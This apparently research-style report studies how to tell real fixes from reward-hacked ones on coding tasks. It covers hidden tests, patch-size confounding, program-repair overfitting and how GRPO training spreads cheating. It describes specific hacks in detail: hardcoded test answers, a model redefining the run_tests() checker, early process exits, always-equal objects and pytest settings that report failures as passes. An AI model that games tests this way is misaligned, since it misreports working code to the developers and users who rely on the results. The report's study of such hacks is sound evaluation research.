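# Telling Genuine from Reward-Hacked Success on Coding Tasks, with Controls for Patch Size

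## Passing tests, solving the task, and the size of a patch

Reward hacking on a coding task means earning the reward, usually by passing a set of tests, without doing the task the tests are meant to check. A language model can pass a test by fixing the underlying fault or by writing code that satisfies that test and little else, and both earn the same score. Researchers in automated program repair encountered this problem in the 2010s with tools that searched for bug fixes mechanically. It matters more now because AI developers train models on test results, so a model can learn to exploit weak tests. The usual way to tell the two kinds of success apart is to run more tests that the model never had access to. Any such comparison must also control for the length of the code, because a measure that responds only to length can appear to detect cheating.

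### How tests grade a coding task

A typical task starts from a real bug report. The model receives the project's code from before the fix, a description of the problem, and tools for reading files and running commands. It returns a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. In this report, the size of a patch is the number of lines it adds plus the number it deletes. The gold patch is the reference fix, usually the one the project's developers merged.

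*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, produces such tasks in bulk. Its pipeline takes a change that a project's maintainers accepted and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. It then restores the project to its state before the fix and checks that the tests fail on the buggy code and pass once the fix is applied. This removes tests that never fail, but the Qwen Team acknowledges that it doesn't catch tests that are too narrow.

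SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark made from bug reports on GitHub. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), a patch succeeds only if the tests that the bug broke now pass and the tests that passed before still pass, so a partial fix scores the same as no fix.

Reinforcement learning turns this result into a training signal. The model attempts a task many times, and each attempt earns 1 if the tests pass, regardless of how it passed them, and 0 if they fail. The training procedure then adjusts the model to produce more attempts like those that earned 1. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates a proxy reward (the tests passed) from a true reward (the answer is right), and defines reward hacking as getting the first without the second. It does this in a small arithmetic game built for the purpose,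 because the true reward is hard to compute for most real software. A later section discusses why training so often settles on stored answers.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several precautions against reward hacking. The training system runs each patch in a separate environment so that a model cannot tamper with the grading from inside its own workspace. The developers also removed later history from the project copies where it could expose the reference solution. A second model then examines every passing submission, and those it classes as successful hacks receive no reward. This last step depends on how well the second model can distinguish hacks from genuine fixes.

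### Visible and hidden tests

Visible tests are those the model can read or run while it works, or whose results determine its reward. Tests that determine reward count as visible even if the model never opens the test file, because training on thousands of rewarded attempts still pushes the model towards whatever passes them. Hidden tests check the same task, but the model never sees them and only the evaluator runs them.

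Hidden tests must check the same task the model was given, because an honest patch will fail a test that requires something the task description never asked for. Evaluators have at least two ways to stay within the description. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) held out a random 30% of each problem's existing tests, up to ten. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave the model tests of single features and held out tests that combine those features, all within the written specification. Randomly chosen hidden tests resemble the visible ones, so a program that fails many of them probably does not implement the general rule. Tests that combine features are harder, and a program with no hard-coded answers can still fail them because its parts do not work together.

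### An invented example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A payroll program has a function that counts the working days between two dates. According to a bug report, it counts public holidays as working days. Three visible tests each supply a pair of dates with a holiday in between, along with the right count. Ten hidden tests use other pairs of dates.

One patch adds 3 lines, each of which checks for one of the three tested pairs of dates and returns the count that the test expects. Any other pair goes to the old code, which still has the bug. The patch passes 3 of 3 visible tests and 1 of 10 hidden ones. The hidden test it passes uses a pair of dates with no holiday between them, which the old code already handled. This patch is a hardcoded hack, meaning code that returns the expected answers for the tested inputs instead of computing them.

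The other patch changes 60 lines. It adds a calendar of public holidays, with rules for those whose dates change from year to year, and rewrites the counting loop to skip them. It passes all 3 visible tests and all 10 hidden ones.

Three quantities describe patches like these:

hidden pass rate = hidden tests passed ÷ hidden tests run

visible-hidden gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

robustness per changed line = hidden pass rate ÷ (lines added + lines deleted)

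The 3-line patch has a hidden pass rate of 0.1 and a gap of 0.9. The 60-line patch has a hidden pass rate of 1 and a gap of 0. Some evaluators would replace the hidden pass rate in the third formula with the share of varied inputs that a patch handles.

### What a failed hidden test can mean

Zhao and colleagues call the visible-hidden gap the "reward hacking gap" and interpret any value above zero as gaming of the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues disagree, arguing that a patch that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of a hack. Khalifa and colleagues have the better argument, and their own models' output supports it.

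One of those models, Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning, had to write a function over lists of numbers. Its code returns 6 for [1, 2, 3], 14 for [1, 4, 9], and 0 for everything else. The first two cases are copied from the two visible tests. We use "deliberate hack" to mean code like this, which is aimed at the tests and is clearly not an attempt at the problem. We use the term without making any claim about the model's inner state.

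On a different problem, the same model sorted an array and capped each element at one more than the element before it. This method is correct except that it doesn't set the first element to 1. Every visible test used an array that already contained a 1, so none of them exposed the missing step. Khalifa and colleagues class this as an ordinary bug, but checking only whether a solution passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one would not distinguish it from the hack.

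Program repair researchers named a kind of failure that falls between these long before anyone trained a language model on tests. In the terms *ComPass* (2026) sets out, a patch that passes the available tests is "plausible". A plausible patch is correct if it behaves like the developer's intended fix, and overfitting otherwise. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so strictly it also covers the copied answers and the forgotten step. The term is most useful when a search fitted a patch to the tests and no one cheated. Repair tools try edits until the tests pass, with no model of what the program is for. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a measurement that 73% to 81% of such patches overfit on two benchmarks, and attributes this to incomplete tests. Language models produce something similar when they solve small inputs by brute force and return a fixed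 guess for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call that a heuristic solution and put it in a grey area short of reward hacking.

How much the distinction matters depends on the purpose. NIST, the US standards agency, argued in late 2025 that only the evaluator's intent matters for a benchmark's validity, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. That is reasonable for a score, because any wrong patch that passes the tests inflates it. Someone who wants to know what training has taught a model needs finer labels. *SimHack* (2026) uses "correct", "hack" and "other", where "other" includes an algorithm that is partly right and happens to fit the examples but misses edge cases.

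How badly a solution does on hidden tests or held-out data is a useful clue to whether it was hacked. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 solutions to competitive programming problems by hand and found a hacking pattern in 60, mostly memorized sample answers. Of those 60, 59 failed every hidden test. The other contained a correct general algorithm alongside stored answers it didn't need. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, reports that most runs score slightly worse on held-out data and that hacked runs stand out for their larger drops. However, its judge could see the held-out scores when labeling the runs, so the agreement between labels and scores is weaker evidence than it looks.

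An honest attempt can also produce a large gap. Suppose the three visible tests in the payroll example all use dates in 2025, and a careless version of the 60-line patch lists only the 2025 holidays. If the hidden tests use other years, this patch gets the same scores as the hack, passing 3 of 3 visible tests and 1 of 10 hidden tests. A reviewer would have to read the code to tell the two patches apart.

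### Why patch size matters

Storing an answer usually takes less code than computing it, so hacks are often short. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found a passing patch for the web framework Django that returns the value the test expects, and another, in a public training set, that skips the exact path the test checks. These two examples are weak evidence of how long hacks are on average. Some hacks are very long. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2,900-line "compiler" that is a lookup table of test inputs.

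Correct fixes are often short too. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) measured security fixes in the Linux kernel and found a median of 7 changed lines and a mean of 15.7, with only 1.8% of fixes above 100 lines. Kernel developers conventionally split their work into small pieces, which lowers the median, but it rises only to 12 when the pieces of a series are added together. Patch size also varies widely between benchmarks. According to *SWE-Proof* (2026), the gold patch averages 14.3 lines in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened part of SWE-bench, and 145.5 in the tasks that *SWE-Proof* draws from the newer SWE-bench Pro. A patch that looks suspiciously small for those SWE-bench Pro tasks would be ordinary in SWE-bench Verified.

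Rajan asked a model to write wrong patches that would still pass the tests, without showing it the gold patch. Of the 91 patches that passed, 28 were the gold patch. When the right fix is only a few lines long, a model looking for the shortest patch that passes the tests will tend to write that fix.

Large patches have more places to go wrong. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile app bugs, reports a median reference fix of 7 lines for the tasks that models solved and 106 for the tasks they did not. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports that its repair agent succeeded on 81.7% of tasks where it wrote 1 to 4 lines and on 41.7% where it wrote more than 100. Most of this difference in the agent's success rate seems to come from the tasks, since the effect of patch size was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for effort and for how hard other systems found the same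 tasks. Difficulty also varies among fixes of the same size. In *DDBench* (2026), which covers bugs in distributed systems, the share of models that succeeded on 6-line fixes ranged from 10% to 90%. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) notes that some long patches consist of repetitive, mechanical edits, which may be easy, while a short patch can involve behaviour that is difficult to trigger.

So patch size is correlated with hacking, difficulty and failure but determines none of them. Statisticians call such a variable a confounder. In *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999) studied popular design measures that earlier studies had found to predict which parts of a program would contain faults. The measures also predicted faults in a large telecommunications system, but none did once the researchers controlled for the size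 of each part. Bigger parts had more faults and also scored higher on the measures.

The same can happen to a measure of cheating. If every hack in a collection had 3 lines and every honest fix had 60, a rule that flags any patch under 10 lines would sort the collection perfectly. That rule would also wrongly flag at least half of the Linux security fixes. An LLM judge, a language model that reads a solution and classifies it as a hack or not, could pick up the same rule without anyone noticing. Judges of code do respond to length and other surface features. The Qwen Team found that when a judge scored web pages from source code and screenshots, the model in training learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that cues in the prompt change verdicts on code even when the code stays the same, and verbosity was among the biases it tested.

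One way to correct for patch size is to divide by the number of changed lines, but this creates a problem that a later section discusses. The alternative is a size-matched baseline, a comparison group chosen to have the same spread of patch sizes as the group under study. For example, *WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired 700 artificial bugs with 700 historical ones by project and edit size before asking judges to tell them apart.

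## Program repair tools on student programs, 2015

Before 2015, most researchers who built program repair tools judged a patch with the same tests the tool had used to find it. A tool that stops searching once those tests pass will always do well on that measure. In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues judged patches with a second set of tests withheld from the tools, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*. They also compared full-length and shortened versions of the same patches, which makes their study an early check on whether small patches are more trustworthy.

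### Two test suites for each program

The programs came from an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis. About 200 students wrote six small programs, including one that finds the median of three numbers and one that counts syllables. The instructor's solutions are 13 to 24 lines long. Students could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, and an automatic grader ran each submission against the instructor's tests. Smith and colleagues collected 998 different buggy versions from these submissions into a dataset called IntroClass.

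Each of the six programs has two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description, dividing the possible inputs into kinds and choosing an example of each. KLEE, a tool that finds inputs that exercise different paths through a program, generated the other from a correct solution. The researchers added tests by hand for any branches KLEE missed, so this suite covers every branch of that solution. In the main experiments, the repair tools had access to the instructor's tests but not to the other suite.

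Both suites are small, with 6 to 9 visible tests per program and 6 to 10 hidden ones. One failed hidden test therefore lowers a patch's pass rate by 10 to 17 percentage points. The averages vary less because they cover thousands of patches.

### How GenProg and TrpAutoRepair search

GenProg looks for a patch by imitating evolution:

1. It runs the visible tests and records which statements execute. Statements that run on failing tests become candidates for change, whether or not passing tests run them too.
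2. It creates a population of random patches. Each one deletes code at the candidate places or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It applies each patch, runs the visible tests, and computes a score called fitness, which is a weighted count of the tests passed.
4. It uses these scores to choose, partly at random, which patches survive, then recombines and mutates them to make the next generation.
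5. It stops when a patch passes every visible test or when it runs out of time.
6. It trims the successful patch to remove unnecessary edits.

TrpAutoRepair, also known as RSRepair, finds candidate places to edit and borrows code in the same way, but it tries random patches of exactly one edit each instead of evolving patches. To save time, it runs the most informative tests first and abandons a patch at the first failure.

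Neither tool writes new code, which limits how a patch can go wrong. A tool that can only delete and copy code could not produce the 3-line payroll hack unless the program already contained those lines. In this study, an overfitting patch is usually the first rearrangement of a student's code that happened to pass the tests.

### Results on the hidden tests

Smith and colleagues took the 778 versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. They gave each tool a quarter, half, three quarters or all of those tests and ran it 20 times at each setting, for 62,240 runs per tool. GenProg found at least one passing patch for 59.9% of the programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%.

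For both tools, the median patch passed 75.0% of the hidden tests. The mean was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. Since these patches passed all the visible tests, the median gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 0.25.

That gap does not reveal whether a patch helped, because the buggy program had failed some hidden tests to begin with. Smith and colleagues therefore also compared each program before and after repair, and found that the tools were unlikely to increase the share of hidden tests passed. TrpAutoRepair did worse the better the program was at the start, and often broke working behaviour in programs that already passed most visible tests. GenProg showed a slight trend in the other direction. Its average effect was negative for programs that had passed less than 75% of the visible tests, and barely positive above that. (The paper also concludes that both tools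 do more good than harm on weak programs, which is hard to square with this result for GenProg.)

For both tools, the hidden pass rate rose with the share of the instructor's suite that the tool received (p < 0.001), although the relationship was not strong and may be specific to this kind of search. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, studied tools that use the tests to work out the value a suspicious expression should have had, then construct an expression that produces it. On a subset of the same student programs, the share of overfitting patches from one such tool, Angelix, fell only from 84% when it received a quarter of the visible tests to 79% when it received three quarters.

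The origin of the tests made a larger difference. Both tools overfit much more when Smith and colleagues swapped the suites, using the generated tests to guide the repair and the instructor's tests to evaluate it. For example, one student's median function passed 5 of the 6 generated tests and 6 of the 7 instructor's tests. It failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg's patch removed one condition and added a rule that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the generated tests has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number is the right answer. The patched program therefore passed all the generated tests, but it failed two of the instructor's tests, one more than the original.

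Another run of GenProg on the same program only added a final "otherwise, return the third number", and this patch works for every input. Smith and colleagues call it a reasonable solution apart from the student's checks for equal numbers, which they consider incorrect. Those checks are right, because when two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median. The student's own correct fix rewrote most of the conditions. This bug therefore had a short correct patch, a short incorrect one and a longer correct one.

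Smith and colleagues also had several patches for the same bug vote on each output. GenProg's patches did no better as a group than individually, because they were too alike for their errors to cancel out.

### Does shrinking a patch reduce overfitting?

Evolutionary search tends to accumulate unnecessary code, so GenProg trims its patches with delta debugging, which removes parts of a change as long as the tests still pass. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues call the result a "minimal repair" in *GenProg* (2012), and Smith and colleagues cite them for the claim that trimming also reduces overfitting. The intuition is that a small change has less room for code that handles only the tested inputs.

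Smith and colleagues tested whether trimming GenProg's patches changed how many tests the patched programs passed in each suite. They compared each untrimmed patch with its trimmed version using a paired Wilcoxon test and found no sign of a change (p > 0.1 in every comparison after correction for multiple testing). They concluded that trimming and overfitting are unrelated.

Both patches in a pair address the same bug and come from the same search, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result, as they could if the short patches in a collection were compared with the long ones. The conclusion is still a little too strong, because finding no difference does not prove that there is none, and the paper doesn't report how many lines the trimming removed or how large an effect the data could have missed. Programs of around 20 lines also leave little to trim. An earlier technical report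 by Smith and colleagues, which used different data covering 956 bugs, put GenProg's median hidden pass rate at 83.3% instead of 75.0% but also found no benefit from trimming.

TrpAutoRepair's results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its patches are always a single edit, yet its median hidden pass rate was the same as GenProg's. The comparison is rough because the two tools search differently and do not fix exactly the same programs.

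Trimming is unlikely to help much, because it relies on the same tests that an overfitting patch already passes. Delta debugging keeps whatever is needed to pass the visible tests and discards the rest. It would remove nothing from the 3-line payroll hack, since each line is there to pass one of the tests, but it could delete every holiday in the honest 60-line patch that no visible test includes.

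Some later evidence favours small changes. Angelix chooses the new expression that differs least from the original, and its predecessor SemFix does not. Le and colleagues report that 75% of Angelix's patches for the student programs overfit, compared with 90% of SemFix's (the counts in their table give 87% for SemFix). On programming contest bugs, the figures were 54% for Angelix and 68% for SemFix. But the tools differ in other ways, such as Angelix's ability to change several places at once, so its advantage may not come from making smaller changes. Le and colleagues also tried a version of Angelix that tests short expressions first but ignores the original one. It overfit more often than the standard version on both datasets, so staying close to the existing code may matter more than keeping the new expression short.

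Even if minimal change explains all of Angelix's advantage, more than half of its patches were still wrong. An evaluator who treats small patches as probably correct would accept most of these wrong patches. The results support holding patch size constant and judging each patch by what it does, but they don't support treating small patches as suspicious.

### Novice programmers overfit too

The students had worked under much the same conditions as the tools. They never saw the instructor's tests, but the grader reported how many they had passed, and their grade depended on that number. Those tests therefore count as visible for the students too.

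The students' fixes also did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The paper's text gives both tools a lower average than the students, while a figure caption puts GenProg slightly ahead, but the differences were not statistically significant. The students' patches varied more in quality than the tools' patches. The scores show that people can overfit to tests they have never read, but not whether a given student misunderstood the assignment or kept changing the code until the score rose.

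### Language models on SWE-bench

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) studied the question for language models and named the 2015 study as one of their two inspirations. They used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Real bug reports rarely come with a test, so many repair systems ask a model to write one. Here, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the bug report, both using the same model. The benchmark's own tests were hidden. Ahmed and colleagues ran everything with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and again with GPT-4o, both old models by late 2026.

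They first checked how often patches that passed the model-written test were still wrong. Of Claude's 229 passing patches, 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden tests, as did 58 of GPT-4o's 176 (33.0%). The models had not yet revised their patches to fit the test, so these figures mainly measure how many wrong patches a weak test misses.

The next experiment let the model revise its work. When a patch failed the model-written test, the model saw the test and the error logs and had up to 15 rounds to change the code or the test. It nearly always changed the code. With Claude, revision produced 22 more patches that passed the model-written test, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests, which raised the overall overfitting rate to 25.5%. GPT-4o's rate rose to 35.9%. Claude's other 8 revised patches passed the hidden tests, but one had already been correct before revision, and revision broke two other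 correct patches, so the net gain was 5 tasks.

Revision may have caused overfitting in the 14 of 22 patches that failed, but the tasks were also probably harder than average, since the model's first attempts at them had failed the test. The study doesn't separate the two explanations. Hiding the test's code and telling the model only whether it had passed did not prevent overfitting, as 13 of Claude's 18 newly passing patches still failed the hidden tests. This fits the experience of the students, who never saw their tests either.

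Finally, Ahmed and colleagues let the model see the benchmark's tests for the fix. Among the patches that passed them, only 5.8% with Claude and 11.3% with GPT-4o failed the project's older tests. However, a patch that hardcoded the expected answers would have counted as a success, because the only remaining check was whether the patch had broken something else. The earlier rates may also be too low, because researchers have since strengthened SWE-bench's tests and caught wrong patches that the original tests accepted.

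### Detectors that work without hidden tests

Program repair researchers have also built tools to detect overfitting patches when no hidden tests are available. Some examine the code for warning signs, such as a large departure from the original program. Some run the patched program on extra inputs, and others use a model trained on past patches. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors of each type on realistic collections of patches for Java bugs. Ten older repair tools had produced 819 of the patches, of which 129 were correct. A repair tool based on a language model had produced the other 170, of which 63 were correct. One detector crashed on about half of the larger collection, so Williams and colleagues left it out of the main comparisons.

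Their baseline was a developer who picks patches at random. If a bug has N patches and K of them are correct, the chance of finding at least one correct patch in n picks is

1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a bug with ten patches, four of them correct, five picks give a 98% chance. For each bug, Williams and colleagues compared the number of picks needed for a 95% chance with the number of patches a developer would have to read after using a detector. On the older tools' patches, random picking was at least as good as the individual detectors on 71% to 96% of the 45 bugs that had a correct patch.

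The comparison is somewhat biased against the detectors because it assumes that the developer reads every wrong patch a detector lets through before reaching a correct one. For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch was correct, so no detector could do better than tie with random picking. On average, two of the five detectors required reading slightly fewer patches than random picking needs for a 95% chance of finding a correct one. None required fewer than random picking needs for an 85% chance.

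The detector Invalidator, which runs extra tests, kept 92% of the correct patches but caught only 35% of the overfitting ones, and took about three minutes per patch. LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model, caught 87% of the overfitting patches but rejected more than half of the correct ones. On the patches written by a language model, none of the five detectors was significantly better than chance on a measure that counts both kinds of error. One detector that relies partly on how natural the code looks accepted 77% of the overfitting patches in that group, possibly because models write natural-looking code whether or not it is correct.

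Williams and colleagues excluded detectors that need a gold patch (the reference fix), because a developer fixing a new bug doesn't have one. Benchmark evaluators usually have one, so they can compare a patch's behaviour with it directly.

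## Small models trained on test results: why hardcoded answers win

The repair tools of 2015 started a new search for every bug, so a patch that overfitted one student's program had no effect on later repairs. In reinforcement learning, each rewarded attempt changes the model that makes all later attempts. If copying the expected answers earns reward on one problem, the model becomes slightly more likely to copy answers on the next. In several experiments with small open models, cheating grew from almost nothing to most of the passing attempts within a few hundred training steps, but in others it barely spread even though the tests were weak.

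### How GRPO scores an attempt

Most of these experiments used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the procedure compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

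Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, earning 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure. If only one attempt passes, the group mean is 1/16 = 0.0625 and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375) ≈ 0.242. The pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.242 ≈ +3.9, and each failure gets −0.0625 ÷ 0.242 ≈ −0.26. In general, when k of n attempts pass, each pass gets √((n − k) ÷ k) and each failure gets −√(k ÷ (n − k)).

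| Passes out of 16 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

A lone pass therefore counts almost four times as much as a pass in a group where half the attempts succeed. This helps when the lone pass is a real solution, since the model rarely finds one. But when a problem is too hard for the model to solve honestly, the lone pass is often a hack, and it gets the same reward of 1. Hacks are also reinforced when they appear alongside real solutions. If one attempt solves the problem and three return stored answers, all four get +1.73, so the hack receives three times as much total reinforcement as the solution. As a result, the way of passing that is more common at the start tends to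 become even more common during training.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how often reinforcement goes entirely to doubtful programs. The experiment used short Python exercises with weak tests and groups of eight attempts. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, a stronger set of tests rejected every passing attempt. Zhang calls these programs wrong, but an audit in the same paper confirmed errors in only about half of all the attempts on which the two sets of tests disagreed.

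GRPO also gives a single advantage to the whole attempt. If a program solves the problem and also contains a stored answer it didn't need, training reinforces both.

Hacks also have an advantage because one trick can work on many tasks. Looking up the input among the examples and returning the matching answer works on both a scheduling puzzle and a geometry puzzle, but an honest solution to the first is little help with the second. Every success with the trick therefore reinforces the same habit, while honest successes reinforce many different algorithms. This is only a difference of degree, because honest solutions also share general skills such as reading the input correctly.

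### Is a table of answers the shorter program?

Program length may also favour stored answers, although this is an argument, not an experimental result. A table of answers gets longer with each visible test, while a general algorithm stays the same length. The table is shorter when c × t < L, where c is the number of lines per stored answer, t is the number of visible tests, and L is the algorithm's length in lines. In the payroll example, each stored answer takes one line and the genuine patch takes 60, so the table is shorter if there are fewer than 60 tests.

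GRPO doesn't reward short programs directly, but a model is more likely to write a short program without a mistake. If it gets each line right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a 3-line program is correct 86% of the time and a 60-line program only 5% of the time. The table would then appear in more groups and get more of the reinforcement. Some forms of GRPO can add to this effect. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so each token (a word or part of a word) in a 100-token passing attempt counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token passing attempt. This length includes any written reasoning, so a short program that follows long reasoning gains little.

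The argument's main weakness is that it treats all lines as equally hard to write. Copying an answer is much easier than writing a line of a clever algorithm, so even a very long table can be the easier program to write, as with the 2,900-line lookup table that Zhao and colleagues found in place of a compiler. Some hacks also don't grow with the number of tests. For example, a command that ends the program before any test can fail takes one line, whether there are 3 tests or 300.

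Some experimental evidence supports a version of the argument based on effort rather than length. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step jobs on a computer, such as cleaning event logs or speeding up a program. The jobs left shortcuts open, including a file of precomputed answers that the instructions didn't mention. Each job had a standard version and a hard version, which had the same shortcuts but required more work to complete honestly. The median honest success took 12 tool calls on the standard jobs and 23 on the hard ones. All 13 models cheated more often on the hard jobs. The cheating rate for OpenAI's o3, for example, rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. The hard jobs also had decoys, hidden checks and tighter time limits, so the extra work may not explain the whole increase.

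### One loophole in every LeetCode problem

In 2025, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. The grader checked each solution by calling a function named run_tests(). If the model's code defined its own run_tests(), that definition replaced the grader's, so the model could write a version that always passed. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole.

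Before training, the model tried to replace the checker with its own in 0.09% of attempts. Each training step covered 256 attempts, in groups of 16, so this would have happened about once every four or five steps. Even so, the model was using the loophole regularly after 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its answers to the evaluation problems passed only the checker it had written. Another 14% solved the problem but also replaced the checker. A copy trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked in about 0% of its answers.

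These results fit the GRPO calculation well. The hack was identical for every problem, so each success made it more likely on all of them. The 14% also shows the effect of rewarding whole attempts, since a correct solution earned the same reward whether or not it replaced the checker. In another run, a perfect detector removed every successful hack from training. Attempts to replace the checker still grew, and the hacking rate crept up to 0.9%.

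The 79% figure depends partly on the prompt. When the researchers explained more clearly what the checking function was for, the trained model hacked about 21% of the time. This was a single run, but it suggests that some of the original behaviour came from confusion about what the model should write. The hack in this experiment was replacing a checker, which is easier to repeat across problems than storing the right answers.

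### Countdown-Code and its transfer to HumanEval

Khalifa and colleagues studied where the first hacks come from. In their Countdown-Code game, the model must use arithmetic to combine a set of numbers into a target, using each number once. It receives a solution file and a test file, and it can edit both.

When Khalifa and colleagues applied GRPO directly to eight models, only two learned to cheat, and the rest got better at the game. They then added a common step, fine-tuning a model on solutions from a stronger one before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and they kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats, because o4-mini sometimes altered the test when it couldn't find an answer.

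A few cheating examples in the fine-tuning data were enough to change how several models responded to reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rarely cheated right after fine-tuning, but the GRPO stage raised their hacking rates above 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B, its hacking rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the problems honestly. This is strong evidence that the cheating examples caused the change.

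The concentration of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. In a separate test with 2,000 training examples, 100 cheats brought Llama-3.2-3B to a hacking rate of about 80%. The same model had stayed below 20% when trained on nearly twice as many cheats among 15,599 examples. This comparison is only suggestive because the training sets also differed in size. But among the 2,000-example sets, Khalifa and colleagues found that higher concentrations led to earlier hacking.

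The trained models also hardcoded answers on a different benchmark, HumanEval, which consists of short Python exercises. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests for each exercise and hid the rest. An LLM judge then looked for solutions that copied answers from the visible tests or returned a fixed value to pass them. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the judge flagged 4% before training and 41% after reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and 3% and 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning.

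The models cheated in the arithmetic game by editing the test or the problem, but on HumanEval they mostly hardcoded answers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit tests rather than one particular trick. Anthropic has reported a wider effect, with hacking learned in production training spreading to other misbehaviour, such as sabotaging safety code. The HumanEval percentages count hacks only among passing solutions, so they would rise if the model hacked more or if it solved fewer exercises honestly. The judge's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial, so some of the flags are probably wrong.

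### Leaky and strict graders

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 GRPO steps on hard programming contest problems, with at most 10 tests each. They ran two graders on the same programs. The leaky grader, which determined the reward, ran the tests with pytest, a common Python testing tool. A program could defeat it by ending the process before a test failed, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or adding a settings file that made pytest report failures as passes. The strict grader blocked all three tricks by calling the program's function directly on the same test inputs and comparing the results as text.

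In one set of runs, where the prompt described the tricks, the pass rate on the leaky grader rose during training while the pass rate on the strict grader stayed near zero. Prompts that prohibited hacking slowed the change but did not prevent it. In the other set, the models learned about the testing environment from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning, and the prompt did not mention hacking. The pass rate on the leaky grader again rose above the rate on the strict grader for all four models. Honest solutions to these problems were so rare that hacks received nearly all the positive reinforcement. Since the researchers supplied the knowledge of the tricks, the runs don't show how often a model would find them on its own.

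The Qwen models sometimes passed the strict grader, but Hu and colleagues report that they did so mainly by hardcoding the test answers. The strict grader blocks tampering, but it runs the same test cases that determine the reward. Catching a program that stores their answers would require different test cases. Gemma-3-12B usually submitted only the one-line command that ends the process, which would be equally short with any number of tests.

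In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment where hardcoding was the main way to cheat. They let Qwen3-8B read but not edit the visible tests for each contest problem, and told it in the prompt that printing the expected outputs counted as success. After GRPO training began, 82% to 91% of the passing attempts on held-out problems were cheats. Only 5% to 8% of all attempts passed honestly.

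When Jiang and colleagues added a strong penalty for cheating, honest passes rose to between 27% and 32% of attempts. Training on test results alone had therefore favoured stored answers even on problems the model could learn to pass honestly. But the permission in the prompt mattered a great deal. Without it, the untrained model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts, and the study did not test whether GRPO would amplify that small rate. The LeetCode run started from a rate ten times lower, but its trick was much easier to reuse.

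Jiang and colleagues also collected 150 attempts that contained a shortcut and still passed the hidden tests. Nearly all of them were working programs with unnecessary special branches added for the visible inputs. These branches make the code longer than the honest program, so a rule that flags unusually short code would miss such hacks.

### Models with and without reinforcement learning

Two much larger models in Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share the same architecture and initial training. According to Thaman, V3's later training relied mainly on supervised examples, whereas R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of its runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was similar in all four types of job.

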